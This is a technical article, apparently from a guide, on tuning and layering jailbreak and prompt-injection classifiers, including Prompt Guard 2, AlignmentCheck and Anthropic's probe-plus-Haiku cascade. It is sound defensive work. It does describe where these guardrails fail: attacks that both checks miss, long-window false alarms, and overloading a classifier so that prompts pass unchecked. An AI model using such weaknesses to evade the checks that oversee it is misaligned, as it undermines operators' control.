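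A lower threshold is justified when each false alarm costs less. For the shop's chatbot in the cost example, the best FPR in the table was 0.1% when a false alarm cost $1. If the shop asked customers to rephrase, and this cut the cost to 20 cents without letting more attacks through, the best FPR would be 0.5%.

An operator can also vary the response with the score. One of the router's suggested setups blocks requests that score 0.9 or more, and adds a warning to those that score between 0.4 and 0.9 but lets them continue. The warning has no more effect than a log entry unless other software acts on it. Many classifiers give extreme scores, so few requests may fall in the middle band, and the setup may still block most of the users it wrongly flags.

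The router's refusals have the same format and success code as a normal answer, so existing applications can display them without changes. However, ordinary error monitoring won't detect a sudden increase in blocked prompts, so the operator has to count responses with the header that records which jailbreak rule matched.

### Long inputs

Many of these classifiers process only the first 512 tokens, so the usual way to check a long document is to split it into windows, score each one and flag the document if any window reaches the threshold. The windows should overlap so that a boundary doesn't split an attack between two windows. With an overlap of 128 tokens, any attack of up to 128 tokens fits inside at least one window.

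Splitting the text also gives the classifier many more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags a share $p$ of harmless windows, and errors in different windows are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless document with $N$ windows is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

Covering 32,768 tokens takes 85 windows of 512 tokens, each overlapping the next by 128. With $N=85$, a false positive rate of 1% per window becomes 57% per document, and 0.1% becomes 8%. To keep the per-document rate at 1%, the classifier could flag only about one harmless window in 8,500.

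Windows from the same document aren't independent. A security manual may trigger dozens of flags and a novel none, so the errors fall on fewer documents than the formula predicts. With a 1% error rate per window, the rate per document could be as low as 1% if all the errors fell in a few documents. Instead of using the formula, an operator can record the highest window score in each of several thousand harmless documents and set the threshold from those scores. Recall will then be lower than on short prompts.

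Requiring two flagged windows would also lower the rate, from 57% to 21% under the same assumptions, but a short attack that fits in one window would get through.

A model with a longer input limit can read long prompts without splitting them into windows, but it may still judge them poorly. opus-research's *Opus Moderation 2* is a fine-tuned ModernBERT-base with seven outputs for toxicity and one for jailbreaks. Its developers first reported a jailbreak recall of 99%, measured on 200 jailbreaks and no harmless prompts. They later tested it on 400 legitimate long prompts from the same forums as the jailbreaks. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged 49.5% of the legitimate prompts, and raising the threshold to 0.7 lowered this only to 42.8%.

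The cause may be the training data, which consists mostly of news comments and chatbot messages. If most of the long prompts in it were jailbreaks, length alone would predict the label. opus-research warns that splitting inputs into windows would make the problem worse, because an 85-window document would nearly always trigger a block. That is likely, but the 42.8% rate is for long prompts, and nobody has published the rate for single windows. The developers deserve credit for putting this result at the top of the model card, since the original test could not have revealed it.

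### What does a second layer add?

LlamaFirewall, Meta's guardrail software, combines Prompt Guard 2 with AlignmentCheck. After each step an agent takes, AlignmentCheck asks a large language model whether the latest action still serves the user's original request. Chennabasappa and colleagues tested both on recorded AgentDojo runs, where Prompt Guard 2 cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 7.5%.

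| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.63% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.53% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.89% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

AlignmentCheck stopped far more attacks than Prompt Guard 2 but also interrupted more legitimate tasks. It took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds on two steps of a printed example, while Prompt Guard 2 takes less than a tenth of a second. Adding Prompt Guard 2 to AlignmentCheck prevents about 40% of the remaining successful attacks and reduces task completion by another 0.4 percentage points, which is worthwhile for most agents.

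The two guardrails missed some of the same attacks. Used alone, AlignmentCheck missed 16.4% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded (2.89 out of 17.63). If it had also missed 16.4% of the attacks that got past Prompt Guard 2, the attack success rate with both guardrails would have been 1.23%. The actual rate was 1.75%, so AlignmentCheck missed about 23% of the attacks that got past Prompt Guard 2.

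This overlap is modest, probably because the two checks use different evidence. Prompt Guard 2 scans the user's messages and the tool outputs, while AlignmentCheck examines the agent's reasoning and actions. But the test used only one type of attack, and Meta ran it on recordings, so no attacker could adapt to the defences.

Adding a second check helps less when it misses the same attacks as the classifier. Suppose a prompt classifier misses 100 of 1,000 attacks, and a second check misses 200 of the same 1,000. If their errors are independent, the second check misses about 20% of the 100 attacks that got past the classifier, so about 20 get past both. But both might fail on the same long fictional prompts. If they share 80 misses, 80 attacks get through instead of 20.

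These figures assume that either check can block a prompt by itself. An operator can instead send a prompt to the second check only if the first flags it, and block the prompt only if both checks flag it.

| | Either check can block | Both must flag |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks let through, independent misses | 20 of 1,000 | 280 of 1,000 |
| Attacks let through, 80 shared misses | 80 of 1,000 | 220 of 1,000 |
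| Harmless prompts blocked, independent errors | About 1.5% | 0.005% |
| Harmless prompts blocked, greatest possible overlap in errors | 1% | 0.5% |

Requiring both checks to agree before a prompt is blocked makes shared misses less damaging but shared false alarms much more damaging. With the greatest possible overlap, the blocking rate is 100 times the rate calculated by assuming the checks are independent. Such overlap could easily occur if both detectors were trained on the same data and react to words such as "disregard".

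The second arrangement, a cascade, lets 280 attacks through here because the first stage misses too many attacks and the second clears too many of those the first one flags. A cascade's first stage needs a low threshold so that it flags nearly every attack, and the second stage can then clear the harmless prompts.

### Anthropic's cascade

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder-free cascade that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a probe that uses the main model's activations, so it adds almost no computation. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, a small text-generating model, and decides by a weighted average of the logits from the probe and Haiku.

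In a month of tests on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a second check, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Refusing every exchange the probe escalated would have blocked about 110 times as many.

Both stages check the model's answer along with the prompt, and they repeat the check while the model is writing. A text-generating classifier can do this with little extra computation because it can reuse its earlier computation as the answer grows. An encoder such as ModernBERT has to process the whole text again each time, since new words can change the vectors of all the earlier ones. It would be better suited to a first stage that checks the prompt once.

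The paper compares four systems. An attack is "high-risk" if it obtains answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk attacks found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
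| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The third system uses 5.4 times less compute than the second, but a newer classifier and better software account for a factor of 3, so the cascade contributes a factor of about 1.8. Replacing the first classifier with a probe then cuts compute by another factor of 8. A ModernBERT first stage would use more compute than a probe, but operators could run it without access to the main model's activations.

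The evidence that the last system is the most robust is weaker than the table suggests, because testers found only one high-risk attack against it in about 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 such attacks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. Some of the questions and rewards also differed between rounds. None of the paid testers found an attack that worked on all eight questions against the two-classifier cascade, but experts outside that programme did.

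Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post about the same work, presents the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. In the paper's comparison, the older design refused 0.073%, so the drop is about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The reduction in added computation is much more impressive, from 23.7% for the original system to about 1%, according to the post.

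Cunningham and colleagues also found that, on recorded jailbreak attempts, the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less than those of two separate language-model classifiers. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more of the same attempts than either did alone. An operator should therefore choose a second layer that works on different evidence, such as the answer or the agent's actions, over another encoder trained on similar prompts. Vassilev's proof implies that no number of layers will stop every attack, but fewer attacks get past all the layers when their weaknesses differ.

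### Keeping it working

A threshold chosen before launch can be badly wrong for live traffic. NeuralTrust set its threshold to flag at most 1% of harmless prompts in its validation data. On outside test sets, the same threshold flagged 33.9% of the harmless prompts in NotInject, 36.9% in a set from Rogue Security and 83.4% in SPML. The company advises users to recalibrate the threshold on their own traffic.

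When attacks are rare, the flag rate (the share of all prompts that the classifier flags) is close to the FPR. In the service with a million prompts, the flag rate is 1.09% and the FPR is 1%. An operator can therefore monitor the flag rate every day and read a sample of flagged prompts if the rate changes. If it doubles after the company launches a product for lawyers, the classifier is probably reacting to legal language. If the sample is full of nearly identical role-play scripts, someone is attacking the service.

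Recall is much harder to monitor because nobody sees the missed attacks. In the same service, about one in 20,000 of the prompts that pass is an attack, so reading a thousand of them would probably reveal none. It is more productive to run a slower, stronger detector on a sample of the traffic and to investigate harmful answers that users report.

Liu and colleagues built the router to record how often each rule matches and how long each check takes. They suggest that a rule that rarely matches may need a different threshold. This is sensible for a rule that identifies maths questions, but a jailbreak rule should rarely match if attacks are rare.

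New attacks should go into the training set along with matching hard negatives, but some attack families should be kept only for testing. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe only on attempts by people whose work had never appeared in the training data, which helps keep one attacker's habits from appearing in both the training and test data.

The router stores each task's changes to ModernBERT as an add-on of about 0.2 megabytes, separate from the shared 573-megabyte base model. After retraining the jailbreak classifier, an operator can replace its add-on without reloading the base model or changing the other classifiers. The threshold still needs to be tested again after each retraining.

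Before each release, the operator should test the whole service as well as the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks by themselves, because even a perfect classifier is useless if the service doesn't act on its output. The operator should send known attacks and difficult harmless prompts through every route, including long documents and multi-message conversations, and check both the score and the final response. This would also catch mistakes such as swapped labels. Cunningham and colleagues also recommend regular attacks by human testers, because developers who rely only on synthetic tests can fit their system to those tests.

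The tests should include heavy load. On an Nvidia L4, a smaller data-centre chip, the router's ModernBERT model ran out of memory on 7% of requests when ten 4,000-token prompts arrived at once. The operator has to decide in advance what happens to a prompt when its check fails. Letting it through allows anyone who can overload the classifier to bypass it, but blocking it can make the whole service unavailable during heavy traffic.
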